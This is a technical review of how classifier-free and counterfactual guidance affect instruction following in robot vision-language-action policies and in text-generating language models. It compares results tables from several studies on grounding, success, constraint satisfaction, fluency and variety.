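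The benchmark's grounding rate is the share of episodes in which the gripper touches the object named in the instruction, and its success rate is the share in which the robot completes the instructed task. The grounding rate is close to a measure of adherence, while the success rate also depends on competence. The researchers also count contact with the training-task object and completion of the training task, to measure how often the robot repeated its trained behavior instead. One episode can count as contact with both objects, so a touch does not prove that the robot was aiming for the object.

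All the models did badly. π0.5 touched the right object in 30.8% of episodes and completed the instructed task in 13.2%, but it completed the old training task in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT completed the instructed task in 0.4% and the old one in 78.6%.

The robot seems drawn to the familiar object itself. When the researchers removed the training-task object from one suite without changing the instructions, average grounding across three models rose from 39.0% to 64.4% and success rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. The robots therefore had some ability to do these tasks but did not use it while the familiar object was in view. Guidance should help most in this situation.

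### Counterfactual Action Guidance

The remedy that Fang and colleagues propose works as follows:

1. Give the VLA the camera images and the instruction, and let it produce a finished sequence of actions, a_c.
2. Produce another finished sequence, a_u, from the same images without the instruction.
3. Combine them as a_u + s × (a_c − a_u). The paper writes the weight as ω.
4. Carry out the combined actions, take new images and repeat.

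The training-free version computes a_u by running the same VLA with the instruction removed. The other version computes it with a separate vision-only model, fine-tuned on the same robot data without language.

The formula resembles ordinary guidance, but it combines the two predictions only after each pass has finished, rather than at every denoising step. The method can therefore be used with OpenVLA-OFT, which has no denoising steps. However, the result is not a sample from the tilted distribution or even an ordinary guided sample, and the paper calls the rule a heuristic. With a flow policy, the two sequences also depend on their starting noise, so unless both passes start from the same noise, part of the difference between them is due to chance, and a weight above 1 amplifies that part too.

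Extrapolating finished actions can also move the arm past its target. Suppose a robot learned in training to take a cup 10 cm to its left, and the user now asks for one 10 cm to its right. The table gives the commanded movement in centimetres, with right as positive.

| Policy | Without instruction | With instruction | s = 1.5 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds fully to the instruction | −10 | +10 | +20 | +50 |
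| Responds slightly | −10 | −8 | −7 | −4 |

The responsive policy needs no guidance, and adding it makes the arm overshoot. The unresponsive policy still goes left at s = 3 and would need s = 10 to reach the cup on the right. A real robot replans after each short sequence of actions, so it can correct some of the overshoot. But one fixed weight cannot suit a policy that responds fully in some scenes and hardly at all in others.

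The choice of the other action also matters. *DeRail* (2026), a study of robots whose instruction changes in the middle of a task, reports a baseline that blends equally the action for the requested task and the action for a randomly chosen other task. It succeeded in only 8.9% of LIBERO trials. This baseline averages the actions instead of extrapolating, but the result shows how easily a mixture of two sensible actions can fail.

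### More obedience, but also more failures at both tasks

The table gives results on LIBERO-CF, averaged over its four suites. Each task had 50 trials, and the guidance weight was 1.5 for π0 and π0.5 and 3.0 for OpenVLA-OFT.

| Model | Source of a_u | Grounding | Success | Completed old task instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | no guidance | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| π0.5 | instruction removed | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
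| π0.5 | vision-only model | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |
| π0 | no guidance | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0 | instruction removed | 31.9% | 9.6% | 27.6% |
| π0 | vision-only model | 37.3% | 10.4% | 25.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | no guidance | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | instruction removed | 5.8% | 0.9% | 76.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | vision-only model | 11.3% | 2.1% | 41.0% |

Guidance made every model touch the right object more often. Among trials in which π0.5 touched the right object, the share that succeeded stayed near 43% (41% with the instruction removed, 47% with the vision-only model), so most of its gain came from reaching for the right object more often rather than handling it better.

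The last column is less encouraging, because guidance reduced completion of the old task much more than it increased completion of the instructed one. With the vision-only model, π0.5 completed the old task 24.7 points less often but the instructed task only 8.5 points more often. Unless some episodes counted as both, about 16% of episodes went from completing the old task to completing neither. OpenVLA-OFT completed the old task 37.6 points less often and the instructed task 1.7 points more often.

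For a user, a robot that stops partway may be better than one that completes the wrong task. With the instruction removed in the other pass, π0.5 still touched the old object in 59.8% of episodes, down from 65.6%, while its completion of the old task fell much further. It is unclear whether π0.5 abandoned the wrong task partway or guidance made its grasp worse.

There is some evidence that too much guidance spoils grasps. When Fang and colleagues varied the weight, higher values kept reducing the shortcut, but values that were too high made the arm's movements less accurate. They chose 1.5 and 3.0 because the models handled objects best at those weights. OpenVLA-OFT could use the weight of 3.0 because it depended more on the image, like the unresponsive policy in the cup example. Its 2.1% success rate suggests that even the best available weight could help it only a little.

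The results differed for X-VLA, a smaller model also tested at s = 1.5. Removing the instruction in the other pass raised its success rate from 13.8% to 19.5%, while using the vision-only model raised it to 17.1%. Removing the instruction also slightly raised completion of the old task, from 39.3% to 42.6%. An increase in both suggests that the robot became better at finishing tasks in general.

### Why condition dropout made matters worse

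Classifier-free guidance normally uses one network trained with condition dropout. Fang and colleagues also tested this approach, fine-tuning π0.5 with instructions dropped at random and using that model for the passes with and without the instruction. They compared it with their own methods on two suites, CF-Spatial and CF-Long.

| Version of π0.5 | Grounding, CF-Spatial | Success, CF-Spatial | Grounding, CF-Long | Success, CF-Long |
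|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no guidance | 39.3% | 24.4% | 51.6% | 15.8% |
| Trained with dropout, guided | 9.5% | 3.7% | 34.0% | 2.7% |
| Standard, instruction removed | 52.0% | 27.3% | 60.7% | 20.9% |
| Standard with vision-only model | 50.7% | 31.6% | 64.2% | 26.7% |

The robot completed the old training task in 86.5% of CF-Spatial episodes with dropout, compared with 56.9% with the standard model without guidance. The team concludes that dropping the instruction weakens the model's response to language.

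This is plausible because the two predictions share parameters. Each example without an instruction trains the network to infer the task from the image. When a scene nearly always had the same task in training, this inference succeeds, and nothing in the data discourages the network from using it even when the instruction is present. The conditional prediction then moves closer to the unconditional one, leaving a smaller difference for guidance to amplify.

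The comparison does not include the dropout-trained network at s = 1, so it cannot directly separate damage to the conditional prediction from harm done by guidance. However, guidance with the other unconditional predictions raised grounding, so the fall to 9.5% most likely means that the conditional prediction had lost much of its dependence on language. Other differences in training may also have contributed, because the standard π0.5 was an officially released model, while the team trained the dropout version itself.

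Dropout does not always have this effect. It worked for the Minecraft agents, whose relabelled goals varied even when the scene looked the same. Frans and colleagues also found that a shared network beat separate ones on goal-reaching tasks, where one state can lead to many goals. One network can probably serve as both models when its training data pair similar scenes with many conditions, but separate models are safer when each scene has its own task.

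Lian and colleagues guard against the same danger in LangForce, although its vision-only and conditional predictions still share most of one network. A vision-language model passes information to the action network only through 64 learned tokens. The model processes its input in order, so each token can draw only on what comes before it. The 64 tokens therefore support a vision-only prediction when they come before the instruction and a conditional one when they come after it. During training, the vision-only prediction's error signal is blocked from reaching the vision-language model so that the shared part does not learn the shortcut. Another training term rewards action tokens that make the instruction easier to guess than it is from the image alone.

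At run time, the policy needs only the conditional pass, so it uses no guidance weight and no extra computation. On SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark unlike the training data, average success rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. Adding the 64 tokens without the new objective raised it by only 2.3 points. On a real arm with four vegetables, successes rose from 71 to 97 out of 120. These tests measured only success, so part of the gain may come from a better grip rather than closer instruction following.

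Ordinary dropout is still used. *Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates* (2026) describes fine-tuning a vision-language-action model while dropping the language instruction 20% of the time to strengthen instruction following, and *Habilis-β* replaces the instruction with a learned null token during training. If a developer tests such a model only in scenes that reveal the task, the tests will not detect any damage to its use of language.

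### Gains that have little to do with the instruction

Park and colleagues also trained their classifier-free guidance baseline with a dropout rate of 0.1, and it did slightly better than the plain model. The breakdown by benchmark shows that little of that gain can be credited to language. The two simulated benchmarks are RoboCasa and DexMimicGen, which tests two-armed manipulation. In the real-world tests, a robot arm moved strawberries and tic-tac-toe pieces.

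| Method | RoboCasa | DexMimicGen | Strawberries | Tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 32.6% | 40.6% | 43.6% | 38.3% |
| Classifier-free guidance | 35.0% | 41.5% | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| Smoothed internal features | 34.4% | 42.4% | 57.8% | 45.0% |
| White-noise guidance | 35.0% | 42.0% | 65.6% | 48.3% |
| ACG | 39.3% | 44.0% | 74.4% | 56.7% |

White-noise guidance steers away from a copy of the policy with noise added to its internal features, and ACG steers away from a copy whose actions cannot influence one another. Both methods keep the instruction in every pass, yet they matched or beat classifier-free guidance on all four benchmarks. Smoothing, which uses no guidance, beat classifier-free guidance on three of them.

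Each real-arm policy learned a single task, so the instruction gave it little information. Classifier-free guidance still added 5 to 6 points, which may be chance, since results varied by 3 to 5 points between repeated runs. It did not make the movements smoother. The average change between successive commands was 1.33 radians per second with classifier-free guidance, 1.31 without guidance and 1.13 with ACG. Park and colleagues conclude that smooth motion matters more for manipulation than a stronger goal does. That holds when the robot's task is already clear, but it is not evidence about scenes like those in LIBERO-CF, where the main difficulty is choosing the right object.

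Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide a clearer case of robots succeeding more often without following instructions more closely in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*. Their method, Residual Affordance Steering, uses the standard guidance formula, although they present it as a way to suppress visual bias. On LIBERO with a blank instruction, it raised π0's success rate from 25.2% to 63.4% and π0.5's from 50.1% to 70.5%. The robot had no instruction to follow, so it must have become better at inferring the task from the scene or at carrying it out.

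The method did not help on instructions that combined familiar objects in new ways. Average success for π0.5 was 48.0% with it and 49.7% without it. Training on many paraphrases of each instruction, written by a language model, raised average success to 55.7%. A higher success rate under guidance is therefore weak evidence of instruction following unless the test includes instructions that the scene does not suggest.

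### Trials on a real arm

Fang and colleagues ran such a test on a real robot arm. In each scene, one task had 20 demonstrations and two others had one each, except in the scene with unseen objects, where the two new tasks had none. They gave each instruction ten times, with π0.5 alone and with guidance from a vision-only model. Their counts over six scenes add up to these totals.

| Tasks | Measure | π0.5 | With guidance |
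|---|---|---|---|
| Well demonstrated | success | 48 of 60 | 52 of 60 |
| Barely or never demonstrated | grounding | 81 of 120 | 96 of 120 |
| Barely or never demonstrated | success | 46 of 120 | 73 of 120 |

Guidance did not hurt performance on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, success rose more than grounding, so the robot also completed a larger share of the tasks it attempted. This differs from the simulation results, and with ten trials per instruction it is hard to know why.

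The gains were uneven. When asked for the left or right of three identical cups, the robot took the middle one in 12 of 20 trials with guidance and 15 without. Guidance helped much more when the robot was told to put only an apple on a tray, in a scene where most of the demonstrations had gone on to add a banana. The robot added the banana in three of ten trials with guidance and eight without. In a pouring task, guidance made the robot choose the requested drink more often, but the number of successful pours did not change, at five out of ten for Sprite and three for Fanta. These counts do not match the paper's statement that success improved in all the multi-step tasks.

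The extra pass added a tolerable delay. Producing 15 actions took 80 milliseconds without guidance, 127 when the same model ran a parallel pass without the instruction, and 133 with a separate vision-only model. The separate model nearly doubled memory use, from 8.5 to 16.5 gigabytes. Training it for the real robot took about an hour on eight H100 processors.

### Better data as a competitor

More demonstrations address the cause of the shortcut. In a further test on four of the real-arm tasks, Fang and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations per task and ran ten trials of each task. The table shows totals across the four tasks.

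| Demonstrations per task | π0.5 | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Guidance helped π0.5 at every number of demonstrations tested, but the model did slightly better with two demonstrations and no guidance than with one demonstration and guidance. With no demonstrations, it never succeeded at three of the four tasks, with or without guidance. The researchers acknowledge that guidance cannot give the model a skill it lacks.

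No developer can demonstrate every task in every scene, so several projects try to get more from existing recordings. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) transforms the scene and the recorded actions together while keeping the instruction, which gives the policy several movements for the same words. Lin and colleagues cut recordings into 33,000 short segments, described each movement in words and removed the images, so the network had to predict the actions from language and joint readings. Mixing these segments into pretraining raised success on real tasks by 45 points over a model with no pretraining, to 83.3%. Part of that gain would come from any pretraining, but they also found that pretraining on the image-free segments alone helped more than pretraining on ordinary robot data alone.

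*CounterAlign* (2026) rewards actions that fit the meaning of the instruction. It improved results most on versions of LIBERO that changed object positions or the task itself, and brought no substantial gain on versions with paraphrased instructions or altered objects. The paper points out that a robot can solve these easier versions largely by replaying the actions it learned for a similar image. Guidance can also help produce training data. *DeRail* reports that successful runs made with its steering method were better for further training than successful runs made without it.

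Lian and colleagues recommend collecting more scenes in which several tasks are possible and only the instruction specifies which one to do. This would raise the bound on what a policy can learn from language. It would also make condition dropout less risky, since the image would no longer reveal the task.

### Instructions about how to move

An instruction can specify how to do a task, such as which end of a carrot to grasp, as well as which task to do. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind ACG, studied instructions about how to do a task. They collected failed episodes from simulated pick-and-place tasks, had a vision-language model write a correction for each, and ran the episodes again.

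For three general-purpose VLAs, the correction rescued 12.8% of the failures, a correction with its content reversed rescued 11.8%, and retrying with different random noise rescued 28.2%. The retry had an advantage because the runs with corrections reused the noise that had led to failure. The similar result for reversed corrections, a fairer comparison, suggests that the content made almost no difference. LangForce did not clearly benefit from corrections either, so a method that helps a robot choose the right object may not help it follow directions about movement.

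The researchers suspect the cause is the usual practice of giving each recording a single instruction. They retrained five VLAs on recordings in which each segment had a new sentence describing how the arm moved. When given a correction, the retrained models moved the arm in the stated direction in about 84% of episodes, compared with about 53% for models trained on the original instructions and 50% by chance. Task success did not rise consistently.

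The study did not test guidance, but its result limits what guidance could achieve. If a policy reacts in much the same way to "move left" and "move right", a higher guidance weight amplifies a reaction that does not depend on the direction. Segment-level training gives guidance a useful difference to amplify, but only for directions like those in the training data. In a new test, *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* placed an invisible barrier on one side of a carrot and told the robot which side was open. In every successful episode, with or without segment-level training, the arm passed over the barrier.

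## Text generation: constraint satisfaction against fluency and variety

Language models also follow some instructions only partly, and a simple program can often check the result. It can look for ten required keywords, count the words in a summary or search for a forbidden comma. This makes adherence easier to separate from quality in text than in a robot arm's movements.

### What the second pass leaves out

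An ordinary language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, so guidance works as it does for a policy that picks actions from a list. The model runs once on the prompt and the text so far, and once on only the text so far. The sampler combines the two sets of logits, draws a token and adds it to both inputs.

Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, point out that such a model needs no condition dropout. It learned from limited stretches of text, so it can already continue a passage without seeing what came before. They write the weight s as γ.

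They also treat the finished text as a sample from the tilted distribution over whole texts. As with a policy, this is only approximate, because the sampler renormalises the probabilities at every step, so the tilt is exact for each single choice but not for the whole text. With guidance, the sampler can therefore choose a word that is strongly associated with the prompt even if it leaves no good way to finish the sentence.

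The second pass need not drop the whole prompt. A chatbot usually receives a system prompt, in which the developer sets the rules, followed by the user's message. If the second pass drops only the system prompt, guidance amplifies the developer's rules and leaves the user's message alone. The second pass can also contain a contrasting prompt:

guided logits = l(contrast) + s × [l(prompt) − l(contrast)].

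Sanchez and colleagues used a chatbot's default system prompt, which calls for an "appropriate" response, as the contrast to a copy that replaces "appropriate" with a word such as "sad". The two prompts differ only in that word, so guidance amplifies only the sadness. *G2* (2025) makes answers more varied by pairing a prompt for a new solution with a prompt for an exact copy of earlier answers.

A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks, called masks. At each step it predicts a token for every masked position, keeps the most probable predictions and leaves the other positions masked. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) describes a form of guidance that adds a second pass, which keeps the partly written response but replaces the prompt with masks. The sampler then combines the predictions from the two passes at each masked position.

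### Early results

In 2023, Sanchez and colleagues tested a guidance weight of s = 1.5 on several families of language models, most of which had no training in following instructions. The largest gains came on LAMBADA, where a model supplies the last word of a passage. LLaMA-7B's accuracy on this test rose from 73.6% to 81.3%.

Factual accuracy did not improve in the same way. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the four GPT-2 models gained up to one point, but all four of the much stronger LLaMA models lost between 1.5 and 3.3 points. The preference for rare choices that Pearce and colleagues described could explain the losses. Suppose a model, asked which city hosted the 1900 Olympics, answers "Paris" 60% of the time and "Antwerp" 20%. Without the question, it would write "Paris" 1% of the time and "Antwerp" 0.05%. The question makes Paris 60 times as likely and Antwerp 400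 times, so above a weight of about 1.6, Antwerp, the wrong answer, becomes more probable than Paris.

The team also tested models that solve arithmetic problems step by step. With guidance, more solutions ended in an answer that a program could read. Accuracy rose at low weights but fell at high ones, where the format stayed correct while the reasoning got worse.

In one chatbot study, people compared replies with and without guidance, using weights from 1 to 6. The preference for guided replies peaked at s = 3, where 75% of votes favoured them for following the system prompt. Relevance to the user's message did not decline until s = 4. The study collected only 611 votes across all the weights, so the exact peak is uncertain.

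### Tests on instruction-tuned models

Developers now usually train language models on examples of instructions and good responses, which is called instruction tuning. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested guidance on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model from Meta, before and after further training to obey system prompts. The table gives the percentage of cases passed.

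| Test | Original, s = 1 | Original, s = 1.5 | Original, s = 2 | Retrained, s = 1 | Retrained, s = 1.5 | Retrained, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic rules | 51.9 | 54.4 | 55.6 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| Realistic rules with distracting examples | 63.3 | 78.2 | 76.8 | 81.3 | 82.1 | 83.9 |
| Guarding an access code | 55.4 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 79.2 |
| Instructions a program can check | 66.6 | 75.5 | 75.1 | 84.0 | 85.1 | 83.4 |

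Guidance clearly helped the original model resist distractions and follow checkable instructions, but most of this gain disappeared after the extra training. On a fifth test, with simple rules and partly hostile users, scores changed by less than two points at any weight for either model.

To avoid strange choices, Mu and colleagues made their sampler discard any token less than a tenth as probable as the most probable one. In the earlier shooting-game example, this rule would exclude the grenade, which had a probability of 0.02 when moving had 0.50. At s = 3, the player would then shoot 99% of the time. The safeguard brought modest gains on text.

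*DIAL* (2026) reports a wider comparison on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with checkable instructions. A response passes only if it satisfies every instruction in its prompt. The comparison covers six instruction-tuned models with 1.2 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

| Model | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 54.5% | 64.7% | 67.1% |
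| Phi-4-14B | 19.0% | 64.1% | 72.1% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.5% | 71.2% | 72.3% | 72.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.4% | 72.5% | 78.0% | 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.3% | 74.7% | 77.1% | 75.4% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 50.1% | 83.7% | 81.3% | 81.1% |

The model with the lowest score at s = 1 gained the most, and the one with the highest score lost two or three points, although a loss that small could be chance. Below s = 1, the pass rate is far from proportional to the weight. Gemma passes 9.6% of prompts without the instructions, 21.4% at half weight and 72.5% at full weight. A response must get many tokens right to pass, so moderately weakening the instructions' influence on each token can make the whole response fail.

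In another test, judges scored Gemma's responses on how well they expressed a requested concept, answered the user's request and read fluently. The combined score rose from 1.06 out of 2 with ordinary prompting to 1.12 at s = 2, so any loss of fluency was smaller than the other gains. The researchers found that guided text became less coherent beyond s = 2.

Their main aim was to avoid the second pass, so they trained a small add-on to reproduce guided predictions at weights from 0.5 to 2. With it, Gemma kept 96% to 99% of its normal output speed, compared with 41% to 86% for ordinary guidance. But the add-on was a poor substitute for a written instruction. On IFEval at s = 2, it scored 53.8% on its own and 77.4% when the prompt also contained the instruction.

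### Why better training leaves less to gain

Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, derived a formula that helps to explain these results. Let q be the probability that the finished text will satisfy the instruction, given the token chosen now and no guidance afterwards. Let r be the ratio of that token's probability with the prompt to its probability without it. As the weight rises slightly above s = 1, the average of q changes at a rate equal to

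the covariance of log r and q.

They derived this for masked diffusion models, but it holds for any single choice from a list. Guidance achieves nothing if the prompt leaves the token probabilities unchanged, or if every available token is equally likely to lead to success. Unlike the variance that governs the average of log r, a covariance can also be negative, so guidance does harm if the tokens most characteristic of the prompt tend to lead to failure.

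Suppose a system prompt tells a chatbot to refuse legal questions, and the first token of the reply decides whether it refuses.

| Effect of the rule on the model | Refuses without the rule | With the rule, s = 1 | With the rule, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Strong | 10% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Guidance helps most when the rule has a weak effect on the model's prediction. Instruction tuning makes that effect strong in many conversations, so guidance can add only a few points. The remaining failures may mostly be conversations in which the rule has no effect, which guidance can't fix.

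The results from Mu and colleagues fit this account. Guidance changed the retrained model's pass rate on cases with realistic rules by less than two points at every weight. The model still failed a third of these cases, so a lack of room for improvement cannot fully explain the small effect. A more direct check would measure how much the system prompt changes the model's predictions in the failed cases.

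The kind of training may matter too. Mu and colleagues trained on pairs of good and bad answers, and in some pairs the bad answer was a response to a different system prompt. Learning to prefer the good answer resembles guidance with a contrasting prompt, so the retrained model may already have much of the benefit that guidance would provide.

Sanchez and colleagues found evidence that guidance and instruction tuning might complement each other. In the language model Falcon-7B, both lowered the entropy of the next token to a similar level but favoured largely different tokens. The later results suggest that the two overlap more when the extra training targets the skill that guidance is meant to strengthen.

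### Learning when to guide

In masked diffusion models, the guidance weight at each step matters a good deal. Researchers had already trained networks to choose the weight for images. *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (Zhou and Van de Cruys, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to do something similar for LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with eight billion parameters, while leaving LLaDA itself unchanged.

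In one task, LLaDA had to write a sentence containing ten given keywords. In another, it had to shorten a sentence to between 40% and 80% of its length. It also had to rewrite positive review sentences as negative ones, and negative ones as positive. Training worked as follows:

1. Give a small policy network the share of steps completed, the share of tokens still masked, the progress on the task, the previous weight and the average probability of LLaDA's predictions.
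2. Let the network choose one of 13 weights from s = 1 to s = 4, and use it for the next one or two denoising steps.
3. Repeat until the text is complete, then score it for meeting the constraint and for fluency. For the rewriting tasks, also score how well it keeps the original meaning.
4. Update the policy network with PPO, using the score as the reward.

Zhou and Van de Cruys then averaged many runs of the trained policy into one fixed schedule for each task. The final schedule thus varies the weight over time but does not respond to the text that LLaDA is writing. (Their γ is s − 1, unlike the γ of Sanchez and colleagues.)

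They measured fluency by perplexity, which is high when GPT-2, another language model, predicts the text poorly. The table gives the share of texts that met the constraint, then the perplexity. The hand-made schedules followed simple curves, and the table shows the schedule that met the constraint most often.

| Task | Best fixed weight | Best hand-made schedule | Learned schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
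| Keywords | 71.4%, 61 | 73.8%, 62 | 74.6%, 56 |
| Length | 76.0%, 302 | 87.2%, 379 | 92.8%, 206 |
| Positive to negative | 99.0%, 185 | 98.6%, 151 | 99.4%, 145 |
| Negative to positive | 32.8%, 137 | 38.6%, 163 | 40.2%, 110 |

The best fixed weight was s = 2 for length and s = 2.5 for the other tasks. The learned schedule clearly improved length control, but on keywords it beat the best hand-made schedule by only four sentences out of 500. The learned schedule also had an advantage on fluency because its training directly rewarded low perplexity. The table has no results at s = 1, so it compares ways of applying guidance but doesn't show how much guidance itself contributes.

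Perplexity does not catch some obvious faults, such as repetition, because repeated words can be easy to predict. In one example with only 30 denoising steps, the fixed weight produced text about a ship carrying "tons tons long tons" of cargo. Guidance may encourage repetition by making every keyword more probable at every masked position. The learned schedules produced less repetition in the published examples, but the researchers did not measure repetition.

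For keywords and length, the learned weight rose during roughly the first half of the process and then fell. For sentiment, it started high (about s = 3.5 for changing positive sentences to negative) and then fell. A model probably has to set the sentiment early, before it generates words that depend on it.

Zhou and Van de Cruys trained a separate policy for each task and did not report testing one task's schedule on another. Results from the hand-made schedules suggest that such transfer would often fail. A steadily decreasing weight worked well for turning positive sentences negative, but it met the length constraint only 65.6% of the time, well below the best fixed weight.

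### Prompts that need no guidance

Averages over a task also hide large differences between prompts. Zhou and colleagues compared s = 3 with s = 1 on 13 types of constraint, with 200 prompts each. Every type included some prompts that needed guidance, some that succeeded without it, and some on which it did harm. They then looked for how early the sampler could return to s = 1 without lowering a prompt's success rate by more than a small margin.

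For prompts that needed guidance, this point usually came early. At the median, 70% of positions were still masked in the keyword tasks, 78% in the length task and 55% in the sentiment task. The model had largely determined whether its text would meet the constraint before it had generated most of the words, much as an image model can determine an image's class before its details.

On 905 prompts with a known stopping point, ending guidance there lowered the success rate only from 83% to 82%. Perplexity fell from 123 to 85, and the average number of network passes fell from 128 to 84. On the full set of sentiment prompts, stopping early raised the success rate from 66.6% to 70.8%, so late guidance had been lowering it.

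Finding the stopping point requires many trial runs for every prompt. A small predictor trained on features of a single run chose stopping points that worked about as well within one type of constraint. On a type it had not seen in training, its predictions were no better than chance.

### Fewer ways to say the same thing

*Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* states that guidance promotes diversity by suppressing generic responses. That may be true of responses to different prompts, but responses to the same prompt can still become more alike.

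In *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models*, Buzzard (2025) measured variety among paraphrases of the same question by generating five for each of many Quora questions. His model generates text by removing noise from vectors that represent tokens, then rounding each vector to the nearest token. He measured quality with BLEU, the overlap of short word sequences with a human-written paraphrase, and variety with self-BLEU, the same overlap among the five generated paraphrases. A higher self-BLEU means less variety.

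| Setting | BLEU | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0.75 | 25.8 | 44.2 |
| s = 1 | 28.9 | 55.4 |
| s = 1, rounding at every step | 34.2 | 78.4 |
| s = 3, rounding at every step | 34.8 | 88.6 |

When the model rounded only at the end, BLEU peaked at s = 2.5 and then fell. At that weight, three of the five paraphrases of a question about a lost Gmail password were identical, whereas all five differed at s = 1. Rounding at every step raised quality much more than guidance did, and adding guidance to it gained only 0.6 BLEU points while greatly reducing variety. The BLEU scores are all somewhat too high because Buzzard gave the model the length of the human paraphrase.

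Quality falls at high weights partly because the guided vectors end up far from the vector of any real token. Late in the process, the conditional and unconditional predictions often lie near the same token, so guidance mostly amplifies their errors. Buzzard therefore tried lowering the weight steadily to zero. This allowed a starting weight of 4 and gave a slightly higher peak in quality. At a weight of zero the model ignores the question, but by then it has chosen most of the words.

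A loss of variety matters most when a user can generate many answers and keep the best. Sanchez and colleagues tested this on 164 programming tasks, each scored by whether the program passed its tests. The table shows how often their smallest code-writing model solved a task within 1, 10 or 100 attempts.

| s | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 17.0% | 22.0% |
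| 1.1 | 11.8% | 18.1% | 20.1% |
| 1.25 | 11.4% | 17.3% | 18.9% |
| 1.5 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 18.3% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 14.6% | 17.6% |

A weight of 1.1 slightly improved the chance of solving a task in one attempt, but every weight above 1 reduced the chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. The model stopped solving many difficult tasks that it had occasionally solved without guidance.
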